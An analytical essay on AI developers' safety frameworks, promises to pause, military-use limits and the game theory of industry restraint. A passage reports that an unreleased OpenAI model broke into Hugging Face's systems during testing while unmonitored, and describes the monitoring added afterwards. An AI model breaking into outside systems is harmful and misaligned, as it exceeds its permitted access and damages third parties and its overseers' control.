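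Anthropic gives its own policy some of the credit for OpenAI's and DeepMind's frameworks, and says they followed within a few months. DeepMind's came eight months after Anthropic's policy, and both companies had other reasons to publish. The British government had asked leading developers for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and DeepMind published its framework four days before a second summit, in Seoul.

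Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. They promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. Four more companies signed later. Soon after the deadline, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs in the weeks around the Paris summit, though xAI's was a draft that covered only future models. xAI finished it in August 2025, three months after its own deadline.

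The deadline could explain all six companies' decisions to publish around the same time even if none of them cared what the others did, just as rain explains why the people in Granovetter's example all open their umbrellas. The signatories that published nothing do not seem to have lost customers or contracts over it, which suggests that the penalty for not publishing was small.

The documents contain better evidence that developers were following one another. OpenAI notes in the footnotes to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework helped it decide which risks to track. Anthropic had introduced its reports in October 2024, and OpenAI adopted the idea six months later, after the Paris deadline had passed. The practice did spread, but developers give up far less by writing such reports than by holding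 back a model.

California, New York and the European Union soon began to require publication, so it no longer shows whether concern for reputation is enough to make companies publish. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document about its legal duties and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance document. Whatever the voluntary frameworks add to the legal requirements therefore depends on reputation and the companies' own motives.

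### What happened to the promises to stop

The most demanding commitment in Anthropic's first policy was to pause training. According to the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety procedures cannot keep up. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

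Anthropic had already relaxed some details. In 2024 it lengthened the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over better testing. In May 2025 it dropped protection against sophisticated insiders from its security standard, and it applied that standard for the first time the same month. Anthropic argued that the dangers the standard was meant to address did not depend much on theft by employees. The change may have been reasonable, but it shows how easily a company can revise a voluntary rule that is about to apply.

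The pause commitment went in February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update yet. Anthropic gave three reasons for it:

- Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not establish that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also left the question open, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
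- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- The safeguards it would need at higher levels might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the strictest level of security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, "currently not possible".

Anthropic also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition", according to Firstpost.

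The first reason is uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous, rather than incentives. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act together. A clear result might have worked like the poll in the experiments by Andreoni and colleagues, by showing everyone at once that others also wanted to change. But a company that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous would struggle to convince its rivals to stop.

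The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The policy acknowledges that this has not happened yet. Anthropic therefore acted on the harm it expected from restraint, and its decision is not evidence of the harm a pause would have caused.

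Its argument also depends on the assumption, shared by the RAND model of two countries, that holding back alone would not make the world safer. But if each additional careless developer makes a disaster more likely, a company that pauses alone still reduces the danger, even if it loses a great deal by pausing.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticized Anthropic for abandoning many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate. This is of little use to rivals deciding whether to slow down, since they cannot count on Anthropic to pause.

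OpenAI had changed its own rules a year earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model that presented more than a medium risk, and would now consider releasing high-risk models with suitable safeguards. This was a smaller change than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. The new element was a section on what OpenAI might do if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then lower its own safeguards in that area, but only if it

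- had rigorously confirmed what the rival had done,
- judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk,
- announced the change publicly, and
- stayed more protective than the rival and shared information to support that claim.

Google DeepMind and Meta also made their promises depend on what other developers did. DeepMind's first framework allowed for pausing development or deployment, or taking other precautions, if safeguards were not ready in time. In the February 2025 version, DeepMind warned that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta promised that month to stop developing a model if it could not reduce the model's critical risks. But Meta counted a risk as critical only if the model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so its model could fall below that threshold if a rival's model had the same abilities.

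| Developer | First framework | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training if safeguards cannot keep up | July 2026: promises to delay only the most capable models, and only with a clear lead or if all close rivals are demonstrably careful |
| OpenAI | 2023: release nothing above medium risk after safeguards | 2025: release high-risk models with sufficient safeguards, halt development at the critical level until it has set standards, and possibly lower safeguards if a rival does without them |
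| Google DeepMind | 2024: put development or deployment on hold, or take other precautions, if safeguards are not ready | February 2025: adoption may depend on what other developers do |

Anthropic's policy had contained such an exception before version 3.0. From October 2024, a footnote allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. The race to the top had helped spread the framework, but by April 2025 Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had all reserved the right to do less if others did less.

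### When a model reached the critical level

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI kept one firm promise to stop. If a model reached the "Critical" level, meaning it could create entirely new kinds of severe harm, the company would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity.

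OpenAI then paused work on Astra. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) and put its largest frontier training run on hold. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first Critical model and set out stronger safeguards for releasing it.

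OpenAI thus seems to have given something up because of its promise to stop, which no one could have learned from the promise's wording. However, OpenAI decides for itself which safeguards are good enough to end such a halt, and less than four weeks passed between its first warning and its plan for release. It also had a second reason to be careful, because another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* mentions both developments, so it is hard to tell how much of the slowdown was due to the framework rather than the break-in.

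In August OpenAI also began requiring new monitoring during reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The monitoring checks every token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. According to Constantin, it adds roughly 20% to the computing required. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

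This is a large and continuing expense, and OpenAI did not make it conditional on its rivals doing the same. A developer has its own reasons to watch its models, since one that escapes during testing can embarrass the company, expose it to lawsuits and damage its systems. Some safety measures may therefore be worth adopting whatever other developers do, at least after a serious incident. Adopting such measures is neither a coordination game nor a social dilemma, and their adoption is weak evidence that the race to the top works.

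### Do low grades cost anything?

If reputation made developers keep burdensome promises, bad safety grades should hurt them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces grades that the Future of Life Institute gave seven companies in the summer of 2025 for existential safety, meaning their preparation for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic came first with a D and Google DeepMind second with a D-minus. The other five got an F, and two of them, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek, scored zero.

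These grades covered companies' research and strategy for controlling future AI, so they are only a rough guide to the frameworks' quality. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how developers manage risk, also gave low marks that summer. Its highest score was 35%, for Anthropic, and xAI's was 18%.

There is little evidence that these grades hurt the companies. One reason may be that no company did well. None earned a C or better for existential safety, and a D gave a company little advantage over an F in attracting customers. INPO's grades had more influence in the nuclear industry because enough plants did well for a bad grade to stand out, and because fellow executives and the insurer acted on the grades. The outside groups that grade AI developers have no power over them.

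Companies' behavior after being graded is more informative. Anthropic had the best marks in 2025 and gave up its pause commitment the following February. Either any reward it received for standing out was too small to make it keep the commitment, or Anthropic expected to go on receiving the reward anyway. OpenAI's framework also drew criticism early on. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 assessment, praised the framework's clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company, but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. OpenAI announced its next rewrite in August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and the first results for Astra. The criticism may have influenced that decision too, but the timing suggests that events inside the company mattered more than its grades.

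Outsiders also know little about whether developers follow their frameworks, and the most detailed information often comes from the companies themselves. On its page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists several ways it fell short in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

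Anthropic's current policy calls for an outside review about once a year, limited to whether the company followed its main procedures. Like the chemical industry's certification, this checks procedures rather than results. Anthropic also plans outside reviews of the substance of its risk reports. The policy requires one if a report covers models able to automate AI research and its public version omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one. In February 2026, before the trust had this power, Anthropic said its models did not yet require such a review.

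### A convention for publishing, a dilemma for stopping

One reading of this history is that publishing a framework became a convention because a frontier developer without one looked bad. Another is that companies copied the commitments that demanded little of them and rewrote the demanding ones, as one would expect in a social dilemma. Each reading explains part of the evidence, because publishing a framework is a coordination game and stopping development is a social dilemma.

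Suppose, as in the earlier example, that publishing a framework lowers a developer's payoff by 1, delaying a model lowers it by 5, and each restrained rival adds 1 to the net gain. Suppose also that an intermediate measure, such as filters that block questions about biological weapons, lowers the developer's payoff by 3.

| Restrained rivals | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net gain from publishing | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
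| Net gain from filters | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Net gain from delay | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

In this model, publishing frameworks spreads easily, filters require nearly every developer to take part, and delay is never self-sustaining. The real pattern is roughly similar. Most leading developers have published frameworks. Anthropic reports that only some companies have introduced filters like its own, although it implemented them alone at a reasonable cost. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now attach more conditions to their promises about stopping or safeguards than they did in 2023.

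The evidence that publishing a framework is a convention is weaker than the number of frameworks suggests. OpenAI's borrowing from Anthropic and Meta is good evidence of influence, but governments had set deadlines for the two largest groups of publications, and later made publication compulsory. That pressure never ended, so it is unknown whether companies would have kept publishing without it. Most likely, a few developers started the practice, governments asked the rest to adopt it, and concern for reputation made it slightly awkward to refuse.

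The dilemma reading has a problem too, because a company can weaken its promise and still show restraint. Nine months after dropping its commitment, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A company that gained by racing in every situation would have no reason to do that. The February 2026 revision shows only that Anthropic did not want to be bound to pause in circumstances it could not foresee, which is compatible with sometimes wanting to pause.

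### What promises about rivals reveal

Developers in a stag hunt would be expected to write conditional promises, since each wants to hold back only if the others do. Anthropic's current policy comes closest. It has two situations in which it promises to delay a highly capable model, defined as one that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or roughly double the pace of AI progress:

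1. Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as long as it needs to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
2. There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case of this kind. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it does.

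In a third situation, a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at a similar cost. Anthropic then promises to make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily to delay.

These promises leave out the case that matters most in a race, where several developers are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic has promised no delay if it has four close competitors and only three of them are careful. Even if each of the four independently had a 90% chance of proving that it was careful, all four would do so only about 66% of the time, or 41% if each had an 80% chance. A norm built on such promises would have a tipping point at full participation, so a single holdout could keep everyone else from being bound.

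OpenAI's clause would fail more gradually. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI is at 8, and a rival releases an equally dangerous model at 3. OpenAI could lower its safeguards to any level above 3, as long as the overall risk did not meaningfully rise. If all other developers adopted the same clause and followed it, their responses to one another could not push anyone below 3, because each would have to stay above the rival it was responding to. But one developer without such a clause would still determine how far all the others could lower their safeguards.

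Showing that one rival is careless is also easier than showing that all of them are careful. Anyone can test a released model's safeguards, and getting around them a few times may be enough to show carelessness. Proving that every close competitor has contained its risks would require access to unreleased models and internal security, which competitors rarely give one another. The conditions that let a developer relax are therefore easier to meet than those that oblige Anthropic to wait. Evaluators inside each company could narrow this difference.

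The clauses do not show whether the developers would keep their word. A company in a pure social dilemma could make the same promise and lose nothing if it expected the condition never to be met. An exception like OpenAI's shows even less, because it covers only what happens when a rival is careless. It does not show whether OpenAI would still gain on balance by cutting its safeguards if everybody else kept theirs. Answering that would require seeing whether a developer waited after its rivals had proved they were careful, even though it could have taken their customers.

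## Limits on military use at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Limits on military use restrict something a large customer wants to buy now and may be able to buy from a rival, whereas safety frameworks mostly restrict things a developer might want to do in the future. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all had limits on military use. Google and OpenAI dropped theirs, while in 2026 Anthropic kept two narrow ones and lost most of its business with the US Department of Defense.

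### The limits Google and OpenAI dropped

In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter protesting Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract, and in June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles. Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

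That October, Google withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so we can't attribute the withdrawal entirely to the pledge. Microsoft and Amazon stayed in the bidding, and other contractors, including Palantir, continued working on Maven.

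Google removed the pledge in February 2025. In a post explaining the new principles, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead in AI. The new principles call for human oversight and respect for international law but do not rule out weapons.

OpenAI had changed its rules a year earlier, in January 2024. Its usage policy had previously banned "military and warfare" uses. The new version dropped that general ban but still prohibited customers from using OpenAI's services to develop weapons or harm people. OpenAI said some national security work fitted its mission, such as helping the Pentagon's research agency secure important software.

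Google and OpenAI gave up limits that had kept them out of work their rivals were free to take, as one would expect in a social dilemma. But they may not have been reacting to each other. The war in Ukraine and rivalry with China had made military work more respectable in the American technology industry, which could have made every company more willing to do it at the same time. OpenAI's ban had also lost it little business until the Pentagon became interested in language models.

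### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic was already a military supplier when its dispute began. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defense and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for defense customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but the terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

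In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause, so Anthropic's rivals faced the same demand. When he met Amodei on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns.

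He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its contractors. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

Anthropic refused the day before the deadline. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons on the grounds that current AI is not reliable enough. He accepted that such weapons might eventually be critical to national defense, and offered to work with the department on making them reliable. He also offered to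 help it move to another supplier.

Just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3.

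Anthropic expected the measures to reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the most it could earn in a year from the $200 million agreement.

### The contract OpenAI took

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, OpenAI said it had three red lines against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two are close to Anthropic's limits, so it is unclear whether OpenAI accepted what Anthropic had refused.

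The main difference is in the wording. OpenAI's contract allows "all lawful purposes". One clause bars the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently, but only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. As The Decoder explained, Anthropic had rejected the "all lawful use" wording because it thought existing law had loopholes.

OpenAI relies more on technical control. It provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety systems and keeps staff with security clearances involved. It argues that cloud-only access rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model running on the device itself. Anthropic's written limits were stricter but harder to enforce, because Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or block forbidden uses.

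OpenAI also says that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing, so that later changes cannot weaken it. The published text gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but not for the law and policy that decide when a human must be in control. The missing date could soon matter, because in June the law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI* (2026) that the Pentagon was about to update its main policy on autonomous weapons.

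On March 2, three days after reaching the deal, OpenAI added a ban on intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. The ban covers personal data bought from companies, which was Amodei's main example. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. These changes moved OpenAI closer to one of Anthropic's limits, and the department accepted them. The ban still begins "consistent with applicable laws" and covers only deliberate surveillance, so it leaves more room for interpretation than a flat prohibition.

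### The courts and the position in late 2026

Hegseth had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts on March 9. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled in August that they were unlawful. She found that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public. Her evidence included an email that a senior Pentagon official sent Amodei the day after the designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

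But Anthropic lost the second case, over the designation under the other law. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend that designation in April and upheld it on September 25 by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and took seriously the danger that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) adds that the majority thought the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing work the contract allowed.

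On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, explained that the dissenting judge had read the law as aimed at sabotage by suppliers, historically with hostile states in mind, rather than at a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November.

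The Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems and bar its use in defense work, but Lin's ruling blocked the wider boycott. The Pentagon's technology chief said in September that the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic and expected to move the rest by the end of the month. Replacing Anthropic thus took about seven months, although the Pentagon had signed a new supplier within hours.

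The courts' disagreement matters for other developers. If Lin was right, Anthropic was penalized mainly for arguing in public, and a company that negotiated the same limits quietly might face a much smaller penalty. OpenAI's experience gives this some support, since it kept control of its own safety systems and nobody designated it a risk. But a developer cannot expect customers to reward it for limits it keeps quiet about. If the appeals court was right, the limits themselves made Anthropic a risk, and a quieter company with the same limits could face the same penalty.

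### Who should set the limits?

Trump and Hegseth argued that a private company should not be able to tell an elected government how to fight. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a limit that seems sensible during negotiations might lead to deaths in an emergency. The Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, said Anthropic proposed in December 2025 that the department call the company in real time to request an exception. Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility, but the Pentagon saw it as a veto over operations.

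Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made a more moderate version of the argument for the America First Policy Institute. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he argued that if the military depends on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses, it cannot be sure what the supplier's AI will do in an operation.

This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and Amodei had accepted its right to do so. It is a weaker reason to stop military contractors from using Claude for unrelated work. Anthropic also denied wanting any role in operational decisions and said its exceptions concerned only broad areas of use.

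The argument is also weaker where the law does not address a use or the buyer writes the rules. Congress has not decided how far the government may use AI to combine purchased data about Americans, and the Pentagon can revise its own policy on autonomous weapons. In such cases, suppliers' terms may be the only outside limit. Europe has a similar gap, because the EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

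If elected officials banned a use by law, the ban would bind every supplier, and none could win the work by being more willing to do it. Amodei and Hegseth could both have accepted such a law in principle. Until there is one, each supplier has to decide whether to refuse work that another may accept.

### Why dropping the limit pays

Suppose a government offers five developers a contract worth 10 in profit. It divides the work equally among those that accept unlimited use, and buys from a developer with limits only if all five have them. Each developer would give up 1 in profit to prevent the use those limits forbid. If any developer drops its limits, that use goes ahead and every developer loses the equivalent of 1 in profit.

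| Rivals that keep the limit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from dropping it | 1 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 4 | 9 |
| Payoff from keeping it | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Net gain from restraint | −2 | −2.5 | −3.3 | −5 | −7 |

This is a social dilemma. Each developer gets a payoff of 2 if all five keep the limit and 1 if all five drop it, but a lone defector gets the whole contract and a payoff of 9. The temptation to drop the limit grows as more rivals keep it, because fewer suppliers are left to share the work. This makes restraint harder to spread than in the earlier examples, where each new adopter made it a little easier for the next.

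The size of the contract also matters. If it is worth only 1 and four rivals keep the limit, a developer gets 0.2 by keeping it too and 0 by dropping it, because the profit only offsets the harm. As the number of rivals keeping the limit rises from zero to four, the net gains from restraint are −0.2, −0.25, −0.33, −0.5 and +0.2, so the limit can hold if everyone keeps it. With five developers, this is true whenever the contract is worth less than 1.25 times what each would give up to prevent the forbidden use.

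Anthropic may well have been in this second situation, considering only the $200 million agreement. Amodei says the company had earlier given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, so it was willing to lose money over who used Claude and how. But in this version the tipping point is full participation, because one developer that does not care about the forbidden use can take the contract, and the others then gain nothing by refusing.

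If every supplier had kept the limits, the Pentagon would probably have gone on accepting them, at least for a while. It had been using Claude under both restrictions since 2024, and Lin found that it had not treated them as a security risk before the dispute. Amodei said that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the restrictions had not slowed the military's adoption of the company's models. The Pentagon's threat to blacklist Anthropic was credible because it could replace one supplier, but it could hardly have blacklisted all the leading developers at once.

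The government had other ways to put pressure on developers, though. It could have used the Defense Production Act, which works even if every developer refuses, or adapted a model with downloadable weights, which needs no continuing permission from its developer. Even if the whole industry had refused, one company changing its mind would have weakened the others' position. OpenAI said that several leading developers shared its red lines, but sharing them is a much weaker commitment than promising not to take a rival's contract.

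The government has since made defection more attractive. A memorandum that Trump signed in June directs agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with administration policy, as Crowell & Moring noted. It also calls for the rapid adoption of advanced models from multiple vendors (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, 2026). Having several suppliers makes each one easier to replace. The memorandum also stops suppliers from disabling or changing a model the military depends on without approval (Constantin, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*, 2026). This may conflict with OpenAI's plan to keep updating its own safety systems. A rival that now adopted Anthropic's two limits would have to expect a penalty as well as the loss of a contract.

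### Consumers and employees of rival firms

Other customers can offset some of what a developer loses by refusing. Many people sided with Anthropic in the first days of the dispute. On the weekend after the deadline, Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in one day.

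The reaction was real but is easy to overestimate. A 295% increase means about four times as many people as usual removed the app that day, and few people remove an app on an ordinary day. The download chart counts new users over a short period, many of whom will never pay. Neither figure measures how many people were still using Claude a few months later. Enough new users would have to become paying customers and stay for the reaction to make up for a lost contract.

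The backlash seems to have affected OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rushed deal had looked opportunistic, and the company added its new language on surveillance that Monday. Public pressure may have improved the contract's terms, but OpenAI kept the contract.

Employees of rival companies also supported Anthropic. In the San Francisco case, 38 people working at major AI companies warned in a brief that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing AI's dangers. OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in Washington in March, in a personal capacity, and another in April. Technology trade associations, retired military officers and former judges also backed Anthropic. The Washington docket lists only one outside brief for the government.

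Such support can help a company in court and make it more attractive to work for, but it does not stop rivals from taking the company's contracts. OpenAI told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and asked it to offer all developers the same terms. Meanwhile, OpenAI was taking over work that Anthropic had lost. As far as anyone can tell, OpenAI's position was sincere, and OpenAI gave up nothing by taking it.

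### Do business customers pay for safety?

Anthropic's business customers reacted less warmly than consumers. More than a hundred told the company they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Defense contractors began reviewing their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to stop using it.

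These reactions came before Lin's injunction in late March. Reuters later reported Anthropic's claim that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business, but the estimates in the San Francisco case were forecasts of what would happen if the full measures took effect. The government's lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen in the meantime. Lin said her injunction had prevented greater harm, so the rise doesn't show that customers rewarded Anthropic for its stand.

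The customers were also reacting to the government's threats, not necessarily to the two limits. A contractor that admired Anthropic's position might still have dropped Claude to protect its own Pentagon work. The episode therefore shows that business buyers will avoid a supplier if using it endangers their other revenue. It provides little evidence of how much they would pay for safety without such threats.

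Business customers have a reason to pay for some kinds of safety. A bank loses money if its AI system leaks customer data or makes things up, so it will pay more for one that doesn't. A ban on using Claude in autonomous weapons makes no difference to how well Claude answers the bank's customers. Most of the ban's benefit goes to other people, and the bank gets its share whether or not it pays. Business customers may therefore pay a lot more for reliability but very little for restraint.

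But suppose some customers will buy only from developers that keep the limit, and their business is worth 3 in total, split equally among those developers. Adding this to the contract worth 10 changes the net gains from restraint.

| Rivals that keep the limit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the loyal customers' business | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Net gain from restraint | +1 | −1 | −2.3 | −4.3 | −6.4 |

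One developer now gains by holding out, but a second would lose by joining it. The loyal customers reward a developer for standing out, which can make restraint worthwhile for Anthropic without giving OpenAI or Google a reason to copy it. A penalty of more than 1 for holding out alone would remove even the first developer's gain. Anthropic kept its limits when it expected a far larger penalty, which suggests that its own convictions mattered more than any reward it expected from customers.

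Competition would reduce the reward further. In the table, loyal customers are assumed to remain equally profitable when they can choose among several restrained suppliers. A sole restrained supplier might be able to charge them a higher price, but a second could undercut it, and once all five offered the same limit, customers would have no reason to pay extra for it. Customers could then keep the norm in place only by refusing to buy from any developer that abandoned it, and they would need to spend more than the defector could earn from the forbidden use. In the example, a developer that drops the limit when everyone else keeps it loses 0.6 from its loyal customers and gains 8 from the government.

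## Recruiting and pressure from employees

A developer may have to listen to its researchers even if it can ignore its critics. The best researchers are so scarce that companies offered them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, as Curi reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026). If enough of these researchers prefer to work under a restraint norm, a developer has to adopt the norm, pay them more or do without them.

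Amodei says Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom came because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always "become much more interested in X", and he says he has seen this happen many times. But he doesn't name X, the companies that copied it or what they gave up to do so, and a company that becomes interested in X may raise its pay offers instead of adopting it.

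Mowshowitz mostly likes this dynamic but doubts that the reasons candidates give are reliable. People who want a job at Anthropic have to show that they fit its culture, so they may cite a practice X whether or not they care about it. Suppose that 20 of 100 recruits chose Anthropic because of X, and that half of the other 80 falsely say they did. Rivals hear about X from 60 people and think it three times as important as it is. They may then adopt practices that hurt them more than the extra recruits help, which is good for safety while the mistake lasts. But a company that later drops X and loses hardly anyone will discover the mistake.

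Anthropic's interviews give candidates a reason to shape their answers. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) describes reports that the company asks candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on an anonymous site that they had admitted they would not be happy. Others reportedly spend more than $4,000 on private coaching before they apply, and a good coach would presumably advise them to answer differently.

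### How recruiting changes the net gain

Suppose five developers each employ a group of researchers who care about X, and each group is worth 2 to its employer. These researchers will leave a developer without X for one that has it, provided there is a vacancy. If vacancies are unlimited, a developer that adopts X alone attracts the other four groups and gains 8. If the other four developers already have X, the fifth attracts nobody by adopting it but keeps its own group, worth 2.

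Now suppose that each adopter can take on new researchers worth only 1 in total. A lone adopter gains 1, and its four rivals lose 0.25 each. When three developers have adopted X, the two holdouts lose 1.5 each, because their researchers can move to any of the three adopters.

| Rivals that have X | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting benefit of X with unlimited vacancies | 8 | 5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2 |
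| Recruiting benefit of X with limited vacancies | 1 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 2 | 2 |

With unlimited vacancies, adopting X brings a reward for standing out. If X costs 3, three developers gain by adopting it and the other two do better without it. With limited vacancies, the penalty for lagging grows faster than the reward shrinks as more developers adopt X. If X costs 1.5, the first two adopters lose, but once they have committed, each of the others gains by joining, so this is a coordination game. Vacancies for researchers are limited. In August 2026 Anthropic had more than 500 open roles, but Fore counted only about 60 in AI research and engineering.

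When every other developer has X, the benefit of having it is 2 in both cases, because a developer without it would lose that much when its researchers left. Recruiting alone can therefore sustain X across the industry only if X costs less than 2. If X costs 1 and vacancies are unlimited, each developer gains by adopting it whatever the others do, but all five end up with the researchers they started with and a new expense. Employers face the incentives of a social dilemma, except that competition here pushes them toward restraint.

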